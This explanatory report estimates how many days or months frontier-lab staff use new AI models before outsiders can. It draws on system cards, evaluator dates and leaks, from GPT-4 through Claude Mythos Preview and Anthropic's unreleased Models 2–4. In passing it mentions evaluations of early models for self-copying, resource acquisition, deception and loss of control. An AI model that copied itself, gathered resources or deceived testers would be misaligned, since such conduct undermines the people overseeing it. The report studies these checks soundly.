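# How far ahead of the public frontier AI lab staff see new models, and what that lead is worth for forecasting

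## The steps from a training run to a public release

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can use and measure a new model before any customer can. Some of them also publicly forecast when AI will become transformative, meaning able to change the economy as much as an industrial revolution. Many outsiders assume that these forecasts are based on evidence the public hasn't seen. When a lab employee says that transformative AI is closer than outsiders think, how many months of such evidence could they have?

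In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of her report, the unreleased models at both companies were far more capable than the public ones. Neither article gives the date on which staff first had these models, so the insiders' lead could have been three weeks or nine months. The length of the lead depends on which two points in a model's development it is measured between.

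### What staff can learn at each step

Developers begin with pretraining, the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Engineers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in its training. Well before the run ends, staff can measure how accurately the model predicts text it was not trained on and compare its improvement with that of earlier models. This accuracy tracks general ability. It doesn't show whether the model can prove a theorem or break into a server, but it can still be striking enough to act on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on the model's tests, safeguards and risks, says that early indications in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour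 before staff could use it widely.

At the end of pretraining, staff know how strong the base model is and roughly when a product could follow. The model is not yet an assistant, and the company may never sell it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep the large model in-house and distil it, using it to train cheaper models for customers.

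Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent, produces a series of checkpoints that staff can try on real problems. Anthropic also has "helpful only" versions, which lack safeguards, so an employee with access to one can see abilities that the finished product will refuse to show. Staff can start using a model before its training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of giving staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, with use broadening over time.

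Internal evaluations score a model's abilities, so the staff who run them know things that colleagues who only chat with it do not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reported that, under measures of 18 November 2026, OpenAI assesses risk at several stages of development.

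In internal deployment, a developer makes a model available to its own staff for real work. This is probably many employees' first direct contact with the model. Over days and weeks they learn whether it can complete tasks in their own codebase, where it goes wrong and how much checking it needs, all of which benchmark scores predict poorly. Even then, knowledge inside the company is uneven. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* estimates that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, which still leaves a good deal that the employee does not know.

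Outside testers get access next, or at about the same time, so a few people outside the company gain real knowledge of the model before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organizations, to test for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. The testers report their results to the company, so some staff learn what the company's own tests missed.

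A model's announcement, its limited release to selected outside partners or testers, and its general release to any ordinary customer may fall on one day or be spread over months. OpenAI published evaluation results for Astra on 1 September 2026 and wrote on 3 September that it was releasing the model "today". But Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organizations would get it first, and that OpenAI had reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. Using 3 September as the general release date therefore slightly understates the lead staff had over the public. Staff learn less that outsiders don't know in these last steps than in earlier ones. They gain data on how customers use the model, and by then many of them will be looking at its successor.

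Some models go through only part of this process. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a system card and offered it to partners for defensive security work, but did not plan to make it generally available. Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected companies to deploy them publicly.

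### Access lead and information lead

The access lead is the time from internal deployment to general release. An undated essay, *Model access for third parties*, uses "model access gap" for much the same idea. The information lead is the time from when staff know what a model can do to when outsiders are told or can measure it. Only the information lead directly affects a forecast, because an outsider who has read reliable scores can update on them without using the model.

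Either lead can be the longer one:

information lead − access lead = (days staff knew before internal deployment) − (days outsiders knew before general release)

Previewing results early shortens a company's information lead without changing its access lead. If staff learn a lot from training curves and the company publishes nothing until launch day, its information lead is longer than its access lead.

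The following timeline is invented. It describes one model in an ordinary year.

| Step | Date | Days before announcement | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves look unusually strong | 10 January | 114 | 149 |
| Pretraining ends | 31 January | 93 | 128 |
| First usable post-trained checkpoint | 1 March | 64 | 99 |
| Internal evaluations finished | 8 March | 57 | 92 |
| Internal deployment | 10 March | 55 | 90 |
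| Outside tester receives the model | 20 April | 14 | 49 |
| Announcement, with scores | 4 May | 0 | 35 |
| Limited release to partners | 11 May | – | 28 |
| General release | 8 June | – | 0 |

The access lead is 90 days. The information lead is 57 days if staff must finish evaluations to know what the model can do, and 114 days if a promising training curve is enough. An engineer who remembers that curve can truthfully say the company was five months ahead of its customers, while a journalist who has only the outside tester's date will write seven weeks.

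Published estimates rarely define when the period before release starts and ends. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers, describes each major model as spending "months as an internal model" before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the period as "weeks or months". The invented model fits both descriptions.

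### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers also disagree about which step begins the access lead. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization. It separates this from development because the system must already be performing tasks. The wording is close to that in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

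Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the requirement that an internally deployed model be exclusive to the lab. They define it as a model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. They argue that such work requires the same controls, and that the public has the same interest in those controls, when the model is also on sale. They call models that only the developer can access "unreleased models" and treat their risks as a related but separate subject. Delaney and colleagues take a middle position, defining "internal use" to include both unreleased models and public models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

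The length of internal deployment depends on the definition. Under Kwon and Casper's wording, read strictly, the invented model is internally deployed for 41 days, until the outside tester receives it on 20 April. Pistillo quotes a looser variant that allows access for a few external experts, which extends the period to 62 days, until the limited release. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, internal deployment continues as long as staff keep using the model for privileged work. These differences mostly don't affect the access lead, which depends only on when internal deployment starts, and both definitions put that at the point where staff begin real work with the model. The start can still be unclear, because a small team that generates training data with an early checkpoint satisfies both definitions, possibly weeks before most of the staff can open the model.

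### Reading the evidence as bounds

Kwon and Casper point out that a released product leaves traces, such as user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and attention from competitors, while internal use leaves none unless the company discloses something. Outsiders therefore have only fragmentary evidence, most of which fixes just one end of the interval. The result is usually a lower bound on the true lead.

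Dates in system cards are the best evidence of the access lead, which is the time between the day staff first received a model and its general release. The card for Mythos Preview comes close to giving both dates. Anthropic gave staff the first early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the limited release on 7 April. Six weeks is a lower bound because there has been no general release. Some staff must also have had a working version slightly earlier, since the 24-hour review came before wide internal use. The start of the information lead is more ambiguous, because there were early indications of the model's cyber skills before 24 February, but staff may well have learned their full extent only afterward. Most cards are less helpful. Pistillo found that Anthropic reported using versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deployment and that OpenAI mentioned internal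 use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5, which shows that staff had a lead but not how long it was.

The date on which an outside evaluator received a model also gives a lower bound on how long staff had it before release, assuming staff had it at least as early. This bound is easily mistaken for the whole period. Delaney and colleagues write that the internal-only period has shortened, comparing roughly six months for GPT-4 with "just three weeks" of testing for GPT-5. They acknowledge in a footnote that the three weeks cover only the access given to the evaluation organization METR, and that internal testing may have lasted longer. The GPT-4 figure is the developer's for the full period, while the GPT-5 figure covers only the evaluator's part of it, so the comparison cannot establish that the period has shortened. The assumption about staff access is also wrong if a company sends a checkpoint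 to evaluators before it opens the model to staff at large. In that case, the date gives a minimum age for the checkpoint, but not a minimum for the staff's lead.

A press leak shows that a model existed by a certain day. Until the model is released, as with the one in Mills' report, we know only that the time from its existence to its release is at least the number of days since the leak. After release, we can count the days from leak to release. In spring 2026, Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* relayed that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud", and that Altman, its chief executive, had told staff it might be ready within weeks. According to *The OpenAI Trajectory*, another secondary page, Spud became GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. If both pages are right, the number of days between the leak and 23 April is a lower bound on the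 time from the end of pretraining to release. It does not show when staff began using the model, and the bound does not hold if Spud was a different product.

Executives' remarks are mostly ambiguous. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, according to Simon Willison's weblog. She didn't name a model or a date. Her remark is some evidence against a hidden gap of several generations at that time, but we can't use it to estimate the gap in months. A remark gives a bound only when the speaker names the model and the step, because "training" could refer to any of the first three rows of the timeline.

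Previews of scores affect the two leads differently. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level results on a mathematics olympiad and would not release it for months. The preview gives another lower bound on the access lead, provided that staff were already using the model for their work. It can give a rare upper bound on the information lead. Nobody could know the result before the contest's problems existed, so the lead on that result was at most the time from the contest to the announcement, though staff may have had other signs of the model's strength for much longer. Labs can also disclose information much earlier in the sequence. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a repost and a weak source, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released figures on the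 company's pretraining progress in an essay of 22 November 2026. Such figures shorten the information lead at the training-curve stage, when outsiders normally see nothing.

An upper bound on the access lead is harder to find. The time from the end of pretraining to public release is a rough one, because staff can seldom do real work with a model before pretraining ends, but companies rarely publish that date.

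## GPT-4, the first Claude, Gemini and o1: leads from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. It released the model on 14 March 2023, so its staff were ahead of the public by at most about seven and a half months. For the other well-known models of 2022 to 2024, outsiders have to estimate the lead from a date given only as a season, a chief executive's remark, a press report or the day a tester got access.

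The table gives the number of days from the earliest useful date to release, or a range where the company gave only a month or a season.

| Model | Earliest useful date | Release | Days | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first version | 14 March 2023 | 287–378 | Training of an early version to first wide offer |
| GPT-4 | August 2022: OpenAI finishes pretraining | 14 March 2023 | 195–225 | Rough upper bound on the access lead |
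| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023: Google publishes scores | 8 February 2024 | 64 | Lower bound on the access lead |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024: outside testers have access | 13 May 2024 | 64–73 | Lower bound on the access lead |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Late January to late April 2024: training | 20 June 2024 | 52–143 | Training to release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Late January to late April 2024: training | 22 October 2024 | 176–267 | Training to release |
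| o1-preview | 22 November 2023: press reports on Q*, a research project | 12 September 2024 | 295 | Research result to release |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024: METR gets access | 12 September 2024 | 15 | Lower bound on the access lead |
| o3 | 20 December 2024: OpenAI publishes scores | 16 April 2025 | 117 | Lower bound on the access lead |

### GPT-4

Accounts of how long OpenAI held GPT-4 before release give six, seven or eight months, and all three figures come from OpenAI. The *GPT-4 System Card* says the company had been testing and improving the model since training finished in August 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the card, says preparations for the launch began in early August. From then to the release on 14 March 2023 is a little over seven months, or eight if August and March are both counted as whole months.

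In the card, OpenAI also writes that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. Readers who copied that sentence soon after the launch recorded "eight months", and their copies lacked the current footnote, in which OpenAI adds that some safety work began before that, on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI seems to have lowered the figure and added the footnote to cover the difference.

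OpenAI's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, mentions "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", and its product page repeats the number. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* that OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining on making the model safer and easier to use. So post-training took up roughly six of the seven months between the end of pretraining and release.

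Lowe's account also shows that "finished training" meant only that pretraining was over in August. OpenAI went on changing the model for months. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of post-training. Contractors ranked GPT-4's answers, OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and it trained GPT-4 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade answers against written rubrics, to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

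Some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late November 2022 using the older GPT-3.5. The version of GPT-4 that customers received was therefore at most about three and a half months old on release day. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on that version on 10 March, four days before the release.

Staff had working versions well before that, but they were rough. OpenAI gave its outside testers versions that it had already fine-tuned, because specialists struggled to use the base model effectively. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its post-training team, recalled in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the first fine-tuned versions were occasionally amazing, often made things up and sometimes gave unhinged responses, according to a machine-made summary by TwinMind. The summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but it fits what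 the public saw in February 2023, when Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and the chatbot scolded one person for not having been "a good user". Microsoft did not confirm until 14 March that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. For about five weeks, then, some outsiders could use the model without knowing what it was, so staff still had an information lead over them.

GPT-4 was not ready to ship in August 2022, but it already had much of its measurable ability, which matters more to a forecaster. OpenAI found that the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. In March 2023 the public learned that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Staff could have measured the multiple-choice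 part of that jump seven months earlier.

Some of them had a good idea of the model's strength before training ended. Shortly after the run started, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, which is its error in predicting text. It did this by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The finished model's loss was very close to the curve. Before training was complete, OpenAI used a similar method to register forecasts of GPT-4's pass rate on short Python problems. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI also wrote that certain abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, performance had fallen as models grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed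 the trend. An employee with these curves could have estimated GPT-4's coding ability before August 2022, but could not have used them to predict which trends would reverse.

Staff could not have known in August how reliable GPT-4 would be at launch, and the versions they saw in autumn 2022 were somewhat weaker than the one customers eventually got. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to reduce GPT-4's false statements. On internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. It did not have access to the final version, which could take in longer texts and, in some cases, solved problems better.

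OpenAI did not disclose when its employees in general started using GPT-4. If the six months of iteration began with a usable model, some staff had one by mid-September 2022, an access lead of about 180 days. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers, more than 50 in all, in August, but this does little to narrow the estimate. The company never stated how long they had access, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked.

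### The first Claude

Anthropic made Claude widely available on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic had published six days earlier, says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, then decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If spring means March to May, Anthropic had trained that version 287 to 378 days before Claude became widely available.

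That count probably overstates the lead on any single model. Anthropic referred to the "first version" of Claude and presumably kept improving it, so customers in March 2023 probably received something better than staff had a year before. Some outsiders also got Claude earlier. In *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic described a closed alpha over the previous few months with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot to Rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, dated a closed beta to late 2022. But organizations still had to request access after 14 March, so that date is a little early for a general release.

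Anthropic delayed deploying Claude because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was cautious about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do. It wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had shrunk. By this account, its staff spent part of 2022 with a model clearly ahead of anything the public could use, until competitors' releases narrowed the gap.

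ChatGPT first showed people outside the labs how capable such an assistant could be. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, six to nine months after Anthropic trained the first Claude. From then on, outsiders had much of the same evidence as Anthropic's staff, although most people still couldn't use Claude. A competitor's release can end most of a lab's information lead in this way while its access lead continues. How much of Anthropic's information lead ended with ChatGPT's launch is a guess, because Anthropic's account gave no scores for the 2022 model.

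### Gemini Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google did not give a month or season for the end of training of its first Gemini models, whereas OpenAI gave a month for GPT-4 and Anthropic gave a season for Claude.

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, on 6 December 2023 and published benchmark scores the same day. Customers could subscribe to it from 8 February 2024. For those 64 days, outsiders had Google's scores but couldn't check them. If staff were already using the model for their work when it was announced, their access lead was at least that long. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023, Google said that Gemini was still in training. If that was true of Ultra, its training ended less than 274 days before release, which sets a loose upper limit on the lead. The lead could therefore be anywhere from two to nine months.

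The evidence on Gemini 1.5 Pro is almost no help in estimating how long Google's staff had the model before outsiders heard of it. According to miclchen, Google reported that outside groups had tested a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks". Google announced the model on 15 February 2024, when it opened a limited preview for developers and business customers, so nobody can have tested a February checkpoint for more than two weeks before the announcement. Much of the testing probably took place afterwards, while Google was widening access in stages that spring.

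### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The main evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one sentence by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". He was comparing Sonnet's age with that of DeepSeek's latest model, so he didn't need to be precise about how long Anthropic had kept Sonnet internal.

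Nine to 12 months before the end of January 2025 puts the training between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first on 20 June and an improved one on 22 October, and Amodei didn't specify which he meant. If he meant the June model, 52 to 143 days passed between training and release, or about two to five months. If he meant the October model, the gap was 176 to 267 days, or about six to nine months. His remark is therefore consistent with a lead of about two to nine months, depending on the model and the training date.

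If by "training" Amodei meant only pretraining, post-training was still to come, and the access lead was shorter than these counts. If he included post-training, staff had a nearly finished product for the whole interval. He may also have been describing a run that lasted three months, from January to April 2024, rather than giving a range for when it ended. In that case only the lower figures, 52 or 176 days, apply.

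The June count is better for most forecasting purposes. Anthropic may well have made the October model by training the June one further. If so, both came from the same pretraining run, and from 20 June onwards outsiders could measure most of what that run had achieved. Staff still had an information lead on the October improvements, but Amodei's remark about early 2024 doesn't show how long it was.

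GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, is also consistent with a lead of a few months. According to miclchen, outside testers had access to snapshots of the model from early March, so staff were probably at least 64 to 73 days ahead of the public. Individual testers may have had the model for less time.

### o1 and Murati's remark

On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*. Some researchers had warned the board about the project, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Later press reports linked Q* to o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, 295 days after the Reuters story.

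Those 295 days are not an access lead, because the press had described a research result in simple mathematics and OpenAI has not disclosed when staff could first use a general model built on it for work. The link between Q* and o1 also rests on reporting, not on a dated account from the company. If that reporting is right, a small group of researchers had reason to expect better machine reasoning about ten months before the public could test it. Most other employees probably learned of it much later.

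METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, 15 and nine days before their release, and finished its evaluation on 9 September. From these dates alone, an outsider could correctly conclude that OpenAI's staff had been at least two weeks ahead. The interval from the Q* reports to the release was almost 20 times as long. Even if staff first had a usable model halfway through that interval, an estimate based on METR's access would miss about nine-tenths of their lead. Staff were still ahead of the public after the September release. OpenAI published scores that day for a fuller version of o1, which customers did not get until 5 December, 84 days later.

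Between the Q* reports and the release of o1, Murati said that the models in the labs were "not that far ahead". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* reported that she was speaking to Fortune. She probably said it on 11 June 2024, the date of the on-stage interview covered in *OpenAI’s Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk* (Kopytoff, 2024).

The Decoder inferred that OpenAI's public models were unlikely to improve significantly in the near future. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, took the remark as confirmation that progress from scaling had plateaued. Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, kept promising major advances, which Scott expected that year.

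OpenAI released o1-preview 93 days after the interview and reported that its new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Scott was right and The Decoder's inference was wrong, at least on mathematics.

Murati may still have been telling the truth. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-4o to free users only four weeks before she spoke, so the public had just caught up with much of what staff were using. The model that became o1-preview may have been far from finished in June. And three months is arguably "not that far ahead", if she meant time rather than ability. But if the reports about Q* are right, OpenAI had known for at least 202 days that the approach worked on simple problems. Her remark would have misled anyone who took it to mean that no jump in reasoning was close.

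Altman had also lowered expectations shortly before a major release. In January 2023, about five months after GPT-4 finished pretraining and two months before its launch, he said of the rumours about it that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", as Kahn recounted. He was referring partly to hopes for artificial general intelligence, which GPT-4 did not fulfil. Still, his comment would not have helped an outsider anticipate the improvement that OpenAI announced at launch.

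### o3

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 with results in mathematics, coding and abstract reasoning. It released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If staff were already using o3 for their work when it was announced, their access lead was at least 117 days. Their information lead on the published scores ended with the announcement.

METR's evaluation again covers only a small part of the interval. METR evaluated o3 and the smaller o4-mini in three weeks, according to miclchen, or 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. An outsider who took the three weeks for the whole lead would have missed at least 96 days of it. The size of this error is clearer than with o1 because OpenAI had named o3 in December, so nobody has to guess whether a rumoured project became the product.

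However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the abstract reasoning test in December, reported after the release that customers had received a different version of o3 from the one OpenAI had announced, and that it scored lower on the same test. Staff had therefore not spent 117 days with the finished product, and outsiders who revised their forecasts in December had used the scores of a model they never got to use themselves.

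## Leads since 2025

Since mid-2025, the most precisely dated evidence on ordinary releases has come from the dates when outside evaluators received a version of the model. miclchen collected these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports, and six are exact enough to calculate a lead.

| Model | Evaluator and first access | Release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
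| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under 7 August and 19 November 2025, which are the dates used in the table.

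Each figure is a lower bound on the access lead. OpenAI's three figures average 21 days and Anthropic's average 10, but the difference probably reflects how early each company brings in evaluators. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo received its first Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before launch, while UK AISI had three working days to test the model. An outsider who knew only of UK AISI's work might have put its lower bound at less than a week.

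A change in testing policy could also shift these dates without changing staff leads. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the six models, only GPT-5 reached an evaluator that early. If Anthropic gave evaluators 20 business days, its figures would rise from about 10 calendar days to 28, and a reader of the table alone would conclude that its staff leads had nearly tripled.

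The "just three weeks" in Delaney and colleagues' comparison is too short even as a measure of METR's access to GPT-5. METR's evaluation took three weeks, but METR had its first checkpoint four weeks before release.

For two models from February 2025, miclchen gives the length of a test but not the day it started. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, so OpenAI's staff were probably at least a week ahead. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, but it lists that report under 4 April, well after the model's release, and some of the testing may have happened after the public had access.

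### How much longer the real leads were

The evaluators' dates for o3 accounted for only about 15 to 21 days of an access lead that lasted at least 117 days. The ratio may differ for later models, because OpenAI announced o3 unusually early and then changed it before release.

The evidence for Opus 4.6 is consistent with a staff lead of one to two months. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. A lead of more than 73 days would mean staff were working with Opus 4.6 before Opus 4.5 was released. That is possible, because development of successive models overlaps, but it seems unlikely for an update of this kind. The lead was almost certainly longer than the 12-day minimum, because staff used snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training.

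There is less evidence for GPT-5.5. SecureBio finished testing two checkpoints on 9 April, 14 days before release, and OpenAI reported internal use of a "pre-final version" without giving a date. Staff therefore had some form of the model for at least three weeks before release, and those dates don't rule out three months.

This kind of evidence doesn't cover Google's recent models. miclchen's list has no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, and METR's list of published evaluations has no Gemini models. Any estimate of the lead at Google DeepMind since 2025 is an extrapolation from the other two companies.

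### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any recent model because Anthropic disclosed the day its staff got the first early version.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after internal start |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gives staff an early version | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 5–35 |
| 26 March | A leak makes the model public knowledge | 30 |
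| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and begins the limited release | 42 |
| May | METR's measurement of the time horizon becomes public | 66–96 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a different model of the same class | 105 |

The information lead was 42 days if it ended when Anthropic published its system card, which gave outsiders their first full set of scores. But some information leaked earlier. Fortune (2026) first reported the leak on 26 March, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. According to The Decoder, the leaked drafts described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and outlined a rollout starting with a small group of early customers. An attentive outsider could therefore have revised a forecast 12 days before the card came out, but only on the basis of the company's own claims.

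Outsiders had to wait longer for Claude Mythos's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measured it in March, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported on it in May. Forecasters who rely on that measure got their new data point at least 66 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The staff may not have known METR's figure for all of that time, but they could watch the model attempt long tasks every day.

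The lead before the limited release was 42 days. METR's March test alone would have given a lower bound of between seven and 37 days, depending on the day METR got access.

The limited release on 7 April let some outsiders form their own view of Mythos. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, said it had "early, unbounded access" to Mythos and other new models, and published its findings. Its engineers knew things about Mythos that most of the public did not, and possibly some that most of Anthropic's staff did not.

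Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to ordinary customers, mainly because of its hacking ability, so the staff's access lead has no end date. The closest substitute is the time until customers could use a model of the same class. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and put Fable 5 on general release on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was briefly suspended after launch.

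The 105-day figure understates the lead for cyberattacks and biology, because Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in those fields, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without those safeguards only to a small number of trusted partners. For most other work, the figure may overstate the lead, because the model the public received in June was newer than the early versions of Mythos Preview that staff were using in February, though staff had probably also moved to a newer model by then.

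### The models Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic disclosed two more unreleased models on 14 August 2026, in a periodic report on the risks of its AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff "heavily used" the stronger of the two, which Anthropic called Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even internally.

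The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July. If its description of Model 2 was accurate on that day, staff were relying on the model at least 30 days before outsiders heard of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release the model. Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November, when METR published a report on Anthropic's research, so the access lead was by then at least 113 days.

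METR's report also disclosed two newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed the training of Model 2 in July, of Model 3 in August–September and of Model 4 in September–October. Counting from those months to 5 November gives the time between the end of training and the public report:

| Model | Training completed | Days to 5 November 2026 |
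|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 97–127 |
| Model 3 | August–September | 36–96 |
| Model 4 | September–October | 7–65 |

The count for Model 4 stops at seven days because METR's work at Anthropic ended on 29 October. The intervals for Models 3 and 4 are estimates of the information lead, because outsiders apparently first learned of both models from this report. These estimates may be too short if staff used the models before training ended, as they did with Opus 4.6, or too long if staff needed time after training to find out what the models could do.

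Model 2 does not fit that reading, because outsiders had known of it since August. For Model 2, the table measures how long the public lacked access, which is an imperfect guide to the staff's advantage. Anthropic kept releasing other models, and if one of those or a competitor's model matched Model 2 in September, the staff's advantage from Model 2 ended then, even though outsiders still could not use it. Model 2 also started with a small lead on one measure, scoring 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

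Company statements are easy to misread while unreleased models exist. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, successors to the June models, it called their cyber capabilities the strongest "of any model we have released". That comparison covers only released models, so Model 2 or Model 3 could have been stronger.

The completion dates also put rough limits on what Mills' sources at Anthropic could have been describing in November. If they meant Models 3 and 4, Anthropic had finished training the older of the two one to three months before METR's 5 November report. METR also found one much older model that had been kept back, listed as "Unreleased 2022", which may be the first version of Claude.

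### OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models

OpenAI tends to announce what an unreleased model has achieved but say little about when staff began using it. Contestants sat the two papers of the International Mathematical Olympiad on 15 and 16 July 2025, and OpenAI announced its gold-medal result on 19 July. The information lead was therefore at most four days, but the access lead was far longer.

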